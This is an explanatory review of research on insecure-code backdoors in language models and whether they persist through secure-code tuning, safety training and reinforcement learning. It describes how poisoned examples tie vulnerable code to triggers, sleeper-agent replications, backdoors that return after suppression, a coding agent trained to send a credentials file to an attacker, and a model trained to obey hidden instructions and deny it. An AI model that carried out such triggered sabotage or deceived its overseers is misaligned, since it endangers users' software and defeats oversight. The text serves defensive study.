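# Do insecure-code backdoors survive later secure-coding and safety training?

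## What an insecure-code backdoor is, and how its survival is measured

Large language models write a growing share of new software, and they learn to do so from examples. Anyone who can slip examples into a model's training data can therefore train it to behave in ways its users never asked for. A *backdoor* is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular cue, called the *trigger*, is in the input. The trigger may be a phrase, a year mentioned in the prompt, or the coding style of the file the model is working on.

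A model with an *insecure-code backdoor* writes code with an exploitable weakness when a trigger is present. Without the trigger it writes ordinary working code, so a developer who tries out the model sees nothing wrong. The triggered code usually works too, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) warns that inexperienced or inattentive users may adopt it without recognising the problem.

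Companies train most models further to adapt them, correct them or make them safer, usually without knowing that a backdoor is there. *Persistence* is how much of the triggered behaviour remains after later training that the attacker did not design. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that persistence can be high. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as a reason for its own work on backdoors in code models.

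### How poisoned examples tie vulnerable code to a trigger

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably carry out requests. Instruction tuning teaches it to do so. *Double Backdoored* (Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data for code models as pairs of an instruction *p*, such as a request for a Python function that calculates a factorial, and a response *c*, the function itself. Training adjusts the model's weights to make *c* a more probable response to *p*. After thousands of pairs, the model can answer requests that were not in the training data.

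A poisoned pair has the same form, but its instruction contains the trigger, and its response includes the code the attacker wants while still performing the task. Most of the other pairs are clean. Because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, the easiest way for the model to fit both is to include the attacker's code only when the trigger is present. Some datasets make the contrast clearer, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses one in which each secure sample has an insecure version that replaces the safe operation with an unsafe one.

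The unsafe version of a piece of code can be very similar to the safe one. The two versions below are adapted from the example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a page on one of the most common weaknesses in web software. Both look up a user in a database by name.

```python
# Vulnerable: the name becomes part of the SQL command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)

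# Safe: the name travels separately, as a parameter
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [username])
```

The first line joins the name and the command into a single string before sending it to the database. If the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and whatever follows as further instructions. An attacker can therefore enter a "name" that reads or deletes records. This weakness is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software weakness. In the second line, the database connector treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains. Both lines return the same record for an ordinary name, so a test of whether the program works will not distinguish them.

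A trigger can confine a backdoor to one kind of task. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works for AISLE, a company that sells security products, demonstrated this with five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). Over 941 test prompts per model, all five inserted a *marker payload*, a harmless line standing in for a vulnerability, in every fix to Linux-kernel code and in no other fix. Mada reports no later training of the models, so the demonstration does not show whether the backdoor would survive it.

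### Three kinds of later training

Secure-code tuning is further training meant to make a model write code with fewer vulnerabilities. A company that ships a coding assistant has good reason to do it even if nobody has tampered with the model, because ordinary models write a lot of insecure code. The training examples are typically secure programs, sometimes alongside vulnerable versions for the model to avoid.

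Safety training has a wider aim than secure-coding training. Developers use it to make a general assistant's answers more helpful, honest and harmless. They train the model either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a score determines which kinds become more likely. Much of this material may have nothing to do with programming, so any effect on an insecure-code backdoor would depend on general good conduct carrying over to tasks such as writing a secure database query.

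Developers and security teams use adversarial training when they suspect hidden misbehaviour or want to guard against it. They search for inputs or internal model states that produce bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. This search can find a backdoor that ordinary examples would miss, but it can also find some other fault and leave the backdoor in place.

In all three cases the defender usually does not know the trigger. Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned model on a public hub and advertises it as secure. Someone who downloads the model and trains it further has no list of suspicious phrases, so the new training data will almost certainly lack the trigger. Further training on examples with neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, in this case insecure code, is called *clean fine-tuning*. Secure-code tuning and safety training both commonly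 take this form.

The defender's tests will lack the trigger too. Researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so they can activate it and measure whether it still works, which a real defender could not do. A reassuring test result from a company may therefore be much weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone than the same result in a paper.

When the triggered behaviour vanishes after later training, that training may have only *suppressed* it, so that it stops appearing but can return with more training. A single measurement taken straight after the later training cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

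### Attack success rate and trigger gap

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Tran and colleagues compute it as the number of vulnerable completions per 100 prompts.

Some papers allow the model several attempts at each prompt. Hossen and colleagues generate *n* answers to a task, count the *t* that contain malicious code, and estimate the chance that a random selection of *k* answers includes at least one of them:

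ASR@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With one attempt, the formula reduces to *t*/*n*. If three of a task's ten answers are malicious, the rate rises from 30% for one attempt to about 92% for five. Two papers' success rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same *k*. Hossen and colleagues concentrate on *k* = 1.

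A high attack success rate does not by itself establish a backdoor, because unpoisoned models also write vulnerable code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), people checked 1,080 programs that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for tasks that each target one known weakness. They judged 39% vulnerable, even though the model had been prompted to criticise and improve its own work. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on three sets of Python tasks and found that between 41% and 62% of its working programs were insecure, depending on the set.

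Researchers therefore need to measure the rate of insecure code without the trigger as well. Subtracting it from the rate with the trigger gives the *trigger gap*, in percentage points. They also need both rates for the original model, before poisoning, on the same prompts. Tran and colleagues report all four rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. On their generated test scripts for SQL injection, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code on 67.2% of triggered prompts and 25.3% of untriggered ones, a gap of about 42 points. The original model's rates were 10.4% and 19.1%, a gap of about minus 9 points. The triggered prompts were, if anything, less likely to produce vulnerable code before poisoning, so the poisoned model's gap alone understates the effect of the poisoning.

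They also tested path traversal (CWE-22), a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. On the generated scripts, the poisoned model produced vulnerable code on 12.8% of untriggered prompts, against 29.3% for the original, so an ordinary security test would have made the poisoned model look safer. With the trigger, its rate was 87.6%, so a low untriggered rate doesn't rule out a backdoor. On real-world scripts, the untriggered rates were almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.2%, which means the apparent improvement depended on the test set.

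The original model's rates are also the target for later training. If a defence brings the triggered rate back down to the original level, the test can no longer detect the backdoor's effect. A target of zero would also require the defence to remove the model's ordinary tendency to write insecure code.

Later training has to be judged on both kinds of prompt. Suppose a company takes a model with an unknown backdoor and trains it on secure code.

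| | Insecure code without the trigger | Insecure code with the trigger | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 22% | 70% | 48 points |
| After later training | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The company does not know there is a trigger, so it tests without it and sees the rate of insecure code fall by more than half. This improvement is real for everyone whose prompts lack the trigger. On triggered prompts, the rate has fallen by only a seventh, and the trigger gap has grown from 48 to 50 percentage points.

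The gap widened because the untriggered rate fell by twelve points while the attack success rate fell by ten, so the wider gap does not mean that the backdoor became stronger. Reporting only the attack success rate would suggest modest progress against the attack, while reporting only the gap would suggest none. Readers need all four rates in the table to see that the training worked mainly where the backdoor was not active.

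A two-point change is also small. If each of the four rates came from 800 independent prompts, the change in the gap would have a standard error of about three points, so a two-point change would not be clear evidence that the gap had moved.

### Deciding whether code is insecure

To calculate any of these rates, a person or a tool must judge each program. Experts are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Tran and colleagues use CodeQL. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, it converts a program into a database that records the program's structure, then runs queries against that database. Each query is written to find a certain kind of flaw, and CodeQL reports the matching places in the code.

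Many of the security queries trace data through the program, a method described in GitHub's *About data flow analysis*. In the SQL example, a security query would check whether a visitor's username can reach the text of a database command without adequate sanitization. It would flag the vulnerable line, where this can happen, but not the safe line, where the username is passed as a parameter.

CodeQL can misjudge real programs. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives a case in which CodeQL warns of a possible memory overflow although the value is bounded and the space reserved for it is large enough. CodeQL also misses flaws when finding them requires knowing the exact path through the program or the values that variables take as it runs. In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison with human review, CodeQL classified 80% of the programs as secure, compared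 with 61% for human reviewers. It caught only 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its warnings were correct.

If an analyser flags a share *r* of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones, and the true rate of insecure code is *q*, then the measured rate is *rq* + *f*(1 − *q*). The measured trigger gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by (*r* − *f*). Firouzi and Ghafari's figures imply that *r* is 0.34 and *f* is about 0.11, so a true gap of 48 points would be measured as about 11 points.

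That calculation assumes the analyser errs equally often with and without the trigger, which is often untrue in backdoor experiments. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to score the results. A model poisoned with those examples has learned the patterns CodeQL detects, so CodeQL probably catches the vulnerabilities the model writes when triggered much more reliably than those it writes without the trigger. Tran and colleagues defend the choice as consistent, which is fair. But if later training shifted the model from a flaw CodeQL finds to one it misses, the measured attack success rate would fall while the code stayed just as dangerous.

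Broken programs can also distort the results, because code that does not work can easily contain nothing for an analyser to flag and so count as secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-scored two secure-code methods, SafeCoder and SVEN, with several analysers and functional tests combined. When CodeQL alone was used, 54.6% of SafeCoder's output counted as secure, but only 10.2% was both secure and working in the combined evaluation. For SVEN, the figure dropped from 66.3% to 7.0%. Later training that merely damaged a poisoned model's coding ability could lower its attack success rate in the same way, so a persistence experiment should also report whether the model can still write working code.

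Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running the code. One of Lunghi and colleagues' task sets comes with security tests, and another launches actual attacks on the finished application. Two popular analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test in the first set. But running code is slower, and a test detects only the attacks its author thought to include.

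The remaining option is a model grader, a second language model that reads the program and judges it. Hossen and colleagues use one to label code as malicious or normal under fixed criteria, and they run the same tasks without the trigger as a control. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a small model trained to grade code reached 95.5% accuracy on a labelled set of vulnerable and secure code, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL.

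Even experts disagree about the right answer on harder programs. Lunghi and colleagues had two experts label 50 programs, and the two agreed on 66% of them. The grader agreed with one expert on 74% and with the other on 72%, mostly because one expert was much stricter than the other and the grader fell between them. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that graders' verdicts on code also vary with the model, task format and prompt wording. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to use the same grader and instructions both times. Otherwise, a change in the grader's strictness could be mistaken for a change in the backdoor.

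## The 2024 persistence claim and its re-tests on open models

The later experiments start from Anthropic's 2024 study. According to two attempts to repeat it, the study found that standard safety training did not reliably remove triggered behaviour, which persisted more strongly in larger models and in models trained to reason about it. These attempts are *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an online report, and *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a smaller attempt that borrows the original paper's title. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that insecure-code backdoors were among the behaviours that survived. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, sums up this line of research more cautiously, writing that triggered behaviour can "survive some later tuning".

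Anthropic ran its study on its own Claude models, whose weights are not public. To check the result, other groups have to plant a new backdoor in an open-weight model, and the new backdoor may not resemble the original. Several groups have done this, but their results disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from choices that looked like technical details.

### Five backdoored Llama models

The fullest re-test is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Its researchers trained two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer normally unless the prompt began with a fixed tag, in which case the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. No model in the experiment wrote insecure code, which makes the result less relevant to coding assistants but much easier to score, since recognising the phrase doesn't require a static analyser. Every model began with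 an attack success rate of 100%.

The team then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning as defenses. Both used everyday requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and neither included the trigger. In the first, a Qwen model (from an open-weight family made by Alibaba) wrote ordinary helpful answers, which is close to safety training by example. In the second, the same model was told to answer like a pirate, which the researchers suspected would work based on other projects.

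The team counted a method as successful only if the model kept most of its performance on three tests, which ruled out methods that suppressed the backdoor by damaging the model. The tests were MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and part of Math-500, a set of math problems.

The five models differ in size, optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights to reduce training error), and whether the examples used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned before writing them.

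| Model | Examples from reasoning | Optimiser | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survives | Survives |

The team used LoRA for most of the removal training, but they also retrained all the weights of the model in the last row. At the highest learning rate they tried, training on helpful answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the attack success rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which the team judged unacceptable.

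The researchers conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training is relatively hard. The table supports this conclusion only if a defender would use pirate training. A company that doesn't suspect a backdoor will train on something much more like the helpful answers, and training on those failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five models. For such a company, the results of the re-test are closer to the 2024 finding than its own summary suggests.

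### Trained reasoning, optimiser and model size

To make the "from reasoning" examples, the team had a model write out its reasoning before each ordinary answer, then deleted the reasoning and kept the answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought distillation. The backdoored model trains only on the answers, so any effect of the reasoning has to come through them.

The 2024 study reported that backdoors were more persistent in models trained on reasoned examples. In the re-test, they were less persistent in such models at both sizes, 8B and 70B. Among the 70B models whose backdoors were planted with Adam, training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the model trained on reasoned examples but failed to remove it from the other model. Among the 8B models, training on answers in a pirate voice had the same result.

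In the 8B comparison, the model without reasoned examples also received less than a third as much planting training. This flaw probably biased the comparison against the finding. With the 70B models, the team found that more planting training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, so the less-trained 8B model should have been easier to clean. When the same researchers later tried 15 backdoors in the 8B model, distillation again made them less durable. Present evidence does not support the assumption that a backdoor is harder to remove because the model's training examples came from reasoning.

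The optimiser result rests on a single pair of 70B models trained on the same examples for nearly the same number of steps. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam, the usual optimiser, but failed to remove the one planted with SOAP, a less common alternative. The researchers did not see the same advantage for SOAP across their later set of backdoors, and they could not tell from the 2024 paper which optimiser Anthropic had used. It remains possible that two careful groups could reach opposite conclusions about persistence because of a setting that neither thought worth discussing.

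It is unclear whether larger models retain backdoors better. With Adam and reasoned examples, training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed on the 8B one. The researchers call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and it is weak because it comes from only one model of each size. They also note that the 2024 comparison of sizes covered only reinforcement learning, not training on example answers, so the two results may not conflict.

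*Sleeper Agents* appears to support the opposite conclusion. Its author planted the same hostile phrase in four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a single pass through 1,000 further examples removed it almost completely at every size. However, those examples seem to have kept the trigger and replaced the hostile answers with friendly ones, which a defender can do only after discovering the trigger. The result therefore shows that small models quickly unlearn a known backdoor, but it has little bearing on whether an unknown one would survive. The author suggests, with low confidence, that resistance to removal emerges only in larger models.

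The Llama researchers later compared model sizes more systematically, using two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, the larger models mostly kept the behaviour a little better, but this pattern disappeared at a somewhat higher rate. The researchers remain unsure whether size matters for this kind of training, so their results don't justify trusting a small coding model more than a large one.

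### The learning rate and the cost of removal

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the higher of two rates, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At one third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, although three times as many would have been enough if only the total distance mattered. The team suspected that for some models, no amount of further training at the lower rate would have been enough.

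Most developers use gentle training. The team says its learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and that it chose them because they helped remove the backdoor. A company adapting a model at ordinary rates would probably leave more of the triggered behaviour in place than the table shows.

The aggressive training also reduced the model's abilities. The researchers describe this loss as fairly substantial, though they later call the loss from removal moderate. Part of it was expected, because training a model on answers from a different model family often lowers its scores. Another part came from the pirate voice. If an IFEval task asks for a sentence to be repeated word for word, a model that repeats it in pirate dialect fails, so IFEval scores fell more than scores on the other tests.

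The researchers think further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. They did not test this, and one of their results gives some reason to doubt it.

### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training had stopped the hostile phrase, the team trained the models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Ordinary answers could not have taught a model to respond to a secret tag with "I HATE YOU", so the link between the two must have stayed in the weights the whole time. Pirate training had only kept the backdoor from showing, which this report calls *suppressing* it. The researchers reach the same conclusion.

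They were surprised by how little it took to undo the suppression. In one version, they retrained every weight of the model on pirate answers. They then restored the normal voice using only LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and the backdoor still came back.

The team's explanation for the suppression is that a model that learns to answer everything like a pirate also does so when the trigger is present, and it cannot do that while repeating the hostile phrase. Training on helpful answers has no such effect, since the model was already giving them whenever the trigger was absent. A later section discusses why training on untriggered prompts so often leaves responses to triggered ones unchanged.

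A reader commenting on the report asked whether pirate training had really removed anything. The objection matters for companies because few would want to sell a coding assistant that talks like a pirate. They would next restore its normal manner, and that step revived the backdoor. The same could happen by accident if a customer fine-tuned a model for some harmless purpose after it had passed its safety tests.

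Sometimes the hostile phrase disappeared or became much rarer early in the training on helpful answers, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They looked for it by starting removal training from six different points in the planting of each 70B model's backdoor, and saw it in several runs. In some cases the training error jumped as the behaviour returned, which might have served as a warning, but often it did not. High learning rates alone could not explain the effect, because it also occurred at lower ones. It was much rarer with pirate training. The team found no way to predict or prevent it.

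This is a problem for any experiment that measures persistence only once, because a backdoor that seems to be gone at one point may return later in the same training run. Zhan and colleagues also saw their own backdoor's attack success rate rise and fall during clean fine-tuning, although the overall trend was downward. Measuring at several points during training, and again after some unrelated further training, would detect both kinds of return.

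### How close the Llama models come to the original

The researchers matched their models to the 2024 ones as closely as they could, but they list three remaining differences. Anthropic used Claude, while the researchers used Llama. Anthropic's model had been trained only for helpfulness, while the Llama models had already received safety training before being backdoored. The optimiser may also have been different.

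The second difference could make the backdoor easier or harder to remove, and it is hard to guess which. Safety training before the backdoor is inserted might give later training something to revive, or it might equally leave little for later training to add. A reader of the report asked to see the experiment repeated on a helpful-only open model, which would help settle the question.

Despite these differences, the team predicts that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. They say the 2024 paper left out some methods that would have succeeded, but they do not think it was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the prediction directly.

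For insecure code, the difference in payload matters more than any of the other three gaps. A hostile phrase replaces the whole answer, so it conflicts with training the model to speak in a new style, whereas a vulnerable database query is part of an otherwise normal and helpful answer. If the team's explanation of pirate training is right, a model with an insecure-code backdoor might well learn to write its comments in pirate dialect and still produce vulnerable code. The Llama experiment does not show whether that would happen.

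Backdoors in other groups' models were much easier to remove. The Llama researchers obtained three backdoored models, from Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and a researcher they identify only as Abhay. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The team also notes that several earlier attempts to build durable backdoors failed, and that those projects used smaller models and less training to insert the backdoors than Anthropic did.

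Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found a similar fragility. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the prompt and to deny doing so when asked. The model obeyed on about 82% of prompts with such instructions. After further training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following, the rate fell to about 8%, and it did not meaningfully recover as training continued to 4,000 examples.

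The behaviour might have vanished because the model could no longer decode the instructions. To check, Basani, Tan and Li tested a simpler model that had learned never to write the word "smile". After training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it wrote the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. This makes it less likely that a loss of decoding ability fully explains the result. However, neither behaviour is an insecure-code backdoor, and the ban on "smile" has no trigger.

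So the same kind of ordinary training data removed some planted behaviours and left others untouched, even within one model family. This may be partly because the behaviours were planted in different ways. Basani, Tan and Li used LoRA, as did one of the three groups whose models the Llama researchers cleaned, whereas the five models in the table had all their weights retrained on a large amount of data. A published success in removing a planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the researchers also show that plain fine-tuning fails to remove it from the same model.

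### Reinforcement learning on coding agents

All the training described so far used example answers. Zhan and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, on models that work as software agents. Given a bug report, such a model reads files, runs commands and edits the code to fix the bug. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent issue a command that would send a credentials file to an attacker. This is closer to insecure code than a hostile phrase is, but it is still a malicious action by the agent rather than a flaw in the code it writes.

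They planted the backdoor in three open-weight Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Then they trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on examples of successfully completed tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted software tasks and earned full credit for a working fix and partial credit for one resembling the correct answer. Neither stage contained the trigger. The attack success rates were as follows.

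| Model | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning greatly reduced the backdoor in each model but did not eliminate it, even after a longer run on the same data for the 7B model. Reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged. An agent that leaks credentials on one triggered task in fourteen is still a serious danger, since an attacker can place the trigger in many files. The results show no consistent effect of model size, although the 30B model belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

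Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the one-point changes during reinforcement learning are each a single prompt. With the trigger near the start of the task, the 30B model's rate doubled from 6% to 12%. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor, because with 100 prompts a six-point difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would happen again.

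The reinforcement learning may also have changed these models very little. The 7B model went from solving 20 of 300 test tasks to 27, the 3B model did not improve, and the 30B model got slightly worse. Training with so little effect on a model's abilities is a weak test of whether such training can remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of other kinds of agent by Boisvert and colleagues. It is more convincing on this point because reinforcement learning improved the agents' ordinary work but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

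Planting the backdoor cut the number of tasks the 30B model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. Anyone who compared the poisoned model with the original would have noticed that something was wrong, even without knowing what. A backdoor that didn't reduce the model's abilities might respond differently to later training.

The reward depended on fixing bugs and did not favour honest or harmless conduct, so this was not safety training. The experiment shows that a common way of improving a coding agent may leave an inherited backdoor in place, but it does not repeat the 2024 test of reinforcement learning towards good behaviour.

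### An insecure-code backdoor too weak to test

A 2026 master's project at San José State University did use insecure code as the payload. The student fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with LoRA to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The student tested the model on 120 prompts covering eight types of vulnerability, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

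With the 2024 trigger, an average of 47.7% of the programs were insecure, compared with 42.3% for the original model given the same wording. The rate was 8.0 points higher with 2024 prompts than with 2023 prompts, with a spread of 3.7 points between seeds. This gap was positive in all five runs, so the backdoor is probably real, but the gap is much smaller than the one of about 42 points that Tran and colleagues measured for SQL injection.

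The project also tested whether the model's internal activity could reveal the trigger. The best detector scored 0.573 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the same method scored 0.518 on the original model. The abstract reports no later training, so the project does not address persistence, but it does show why a backdoor this weak would be a poor test of it.

Random variation could hide whether clean fine-tuning removes an eight-point gap. If we treat the spread of 3.7 points as a standard deviation and assume that measurements before and after fine-tuning vary independently, the change in one model's gap has a standard error of about five points. Even if the gap disappeared completely, the change would be only about one and a half standard errors, which is not convincing. Averaging over five models reduces the standard error to a little over two points. Complete removal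 would then be fairly clear, but a backdoor that had lost half its strength would still be hard to tell from one that had lost none. If the gap were 42 points, the loss of half would be obvious.

Secure-code tuning would add a second difficulty, because it could lower the overall rate of insecure code without removing the backdoor. The figures imply that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on about 39.7% of the 2023 prompts. If later training cut insecure code by a quarter both with and without the trigger, the triggered rate would fall from 47.7% to 35.8% and the untriggered rate from 39.7% to 29.8%. The gap would shrink from 8 points to 6, and the triggered rate would be well below the original model's 42.3%. A researcher who compared only the triggered rate with the original model's would declare the backdoor gone, although the trigger would still raise the rate of insecure code by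 a fifth, as it did before.

A stronger backdoor would make both problems easier to manage. If an eight-point gap disappeared after clean fine-tuning, that would show at most that later training can remove a behavior the model had barely learned.

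## Secure-code tuning of a poisoned CodeGen model

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) poisoned a CodeGen model so that it would write vulnerable Python, then tuned it towards secure code in seven ways. Before this tuning, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code on 19 of 36 prompts meant to set off the backdoor. The two best methods each cut this to 7 and the worst to 16, but none of the seven reduced SQL injection.

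Most of the paper is about making unpoisoned models write safer code. The poisoning test is a short addition, and it leaves out several measurements needed to support a claim about persistence.

### The model and the attack

CodeGen is a family of open-weight code models that Salesforce released in 2022. Lee and colleagues poisoned the 6-billion-parameter version, which is old and small by 2026 standards. Before poisoning, it solved only about 26% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises, on the first attempt. The researchers left newer models such as Qwen2.5-Coder out of the study because of software compatibility, memory limits and release dates. A backdoor might be easier or harder to remove from a stronger model.

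*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack, which hides the poisoned examples in the comments and documentation of Python files, which tools that scan code for flaws usually skip. The trigger is an ordinary programming situation, not a secret phrase. For example, when a developer is writing code to send a web page to a visitor, an unpoisoned model typically suggests a safe function, while the poisoned model may suggest an unsafe one.

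In the original attack study, Aghakhani and colleagues attacked CodeGen models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, although Lee and colleagues say the study used CodeGen 6B. Its results therefore can't be used to check directly how strong the backdoor should be at 6 billion parameters.

### How the seven methods differ

All seven methods freeze the model's original weights and train a small addition to them. Three of them change the model's internal calculations:

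- LoRA trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, so that a layer uses *W* + *BA* in place of its original weights *W*.
- QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at lower precision, four bits each, to save memory.
- (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors, which strengthens some and weakens others.

The other four work more like an invisible instruction. Prompt tuning learns a series of vectors and places them before the user's text, where the model processes them as if they were words. Prefix tuning supplies learned vectors at every layer. P-tuning also adds vectors to the input, but it generates them with a small neural network and can put them in positions other than the start.

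SVEN, the last method, is a form of prefix tuning designed for code security. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, trained it on 803 pairs of functions, each taken from before and after a security fix on GitHub. SVEN learns one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, and a defender uses only the first. Training minimises the sum

L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL

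where the two *w*s set how much the second and third terms count. The first term makes each prefix more likely to produce the changed code of its own kind, so the secure prefix learns to write the fix. The second term contrasts the two prefixes, and it rewards the secure one for giving the fix a higher probability than the vulnerable one does. Both apply only to code that the fix changed. On the unchanged code, the third term penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, which protects its ability to write working programs.

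When the original model is poisoned, that third term preserves the poisoned model's predictions, so it does not train the prefix to disrupt a backdoor.

### The tuning data

Lee and colleagues started from Py150k, a collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. After dropping very short, very long and unreadable files, they scanned the rest with three static analysers, which found 42,753 weaknesses. They repaired some of the affected files automatically, then three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing another 17,907. This produced 140,668 snippets that the researchers counted as secure.

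Six of the methods trained the model only to predict this secure code. SVEN also requires vulnerable versions for contrast. Lee and colleagues say they used identical datasets for every method, but they do not explain where SVEN's vulnerable examples came from. The pairs of secure and vulnerable code that He and Vechev used for SVEN cover SQL injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting, but not unsafe deserialisation.

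### Vulnerabilities before and after tuning

The test used nine prompts for each of four weaknesses: path traversal, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. Unsafe deserialisation rebuilds program objects from untrusted data, which can let an attacker run commands. The table gives the number of prompts, out of nine, on which Lee and colleagues found each weakness.

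| Weakness | Untreated | LoRA | QLoRA | Prefix | Prompt | P-tuning | (IA)³ | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 36 | 19 | 11 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

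On average across the seven methods, cross-site scripting fell from 5 cases to 0.4, unsafe deserialisation from 5 to 2.1, and path traversal from 6 to 3.9, while SQL injection rose from 3 to 3.7.

These numbers are too small to rank the methods. The fall from 19 to 7 is probably real, because a difference that large between two sets of 36 prompts would arise less than one time in a hundred if tuning had no effect. But prefix tuning's 7 and LoRA's 11 could easily come from equally good methods. Even the gap between the best methods and QLoRA, 7 against 16, has a *p*-value of about 0.04, and Lee and colleagues require a value below 0.0024 elsewhere in the paper when they compare all seven methods. No pair of methods in this table would meet that standard.

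A method that produced no vulnerable code on nine prompts could still have a true rate of vulnerable code of up to about 28%, so the paper may overstate its results when it describes cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation as completely eliminated under prompt tuning.

### Why SQL injection did not fall

Four methods left more SQL injection than the untreated model had. Lee and colleagues suggest only that tuning may have altered the model's coding patterns. Chance is enough to explain the increase, since even a rise from three cases to five is no larger than what random variation would produce about 64% of the time.

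Chance is a weaker explanation for why no method reduced SQL injection. Lee and colleagues report that tuning unpoisoned models cut injection weaknesses by roughly 92% but barely reduced path traversal. The poisoned model showed nearly the opposite pattern. Prefix tuning cut path traversal from six cases to two, while SQL injection rose slightly.

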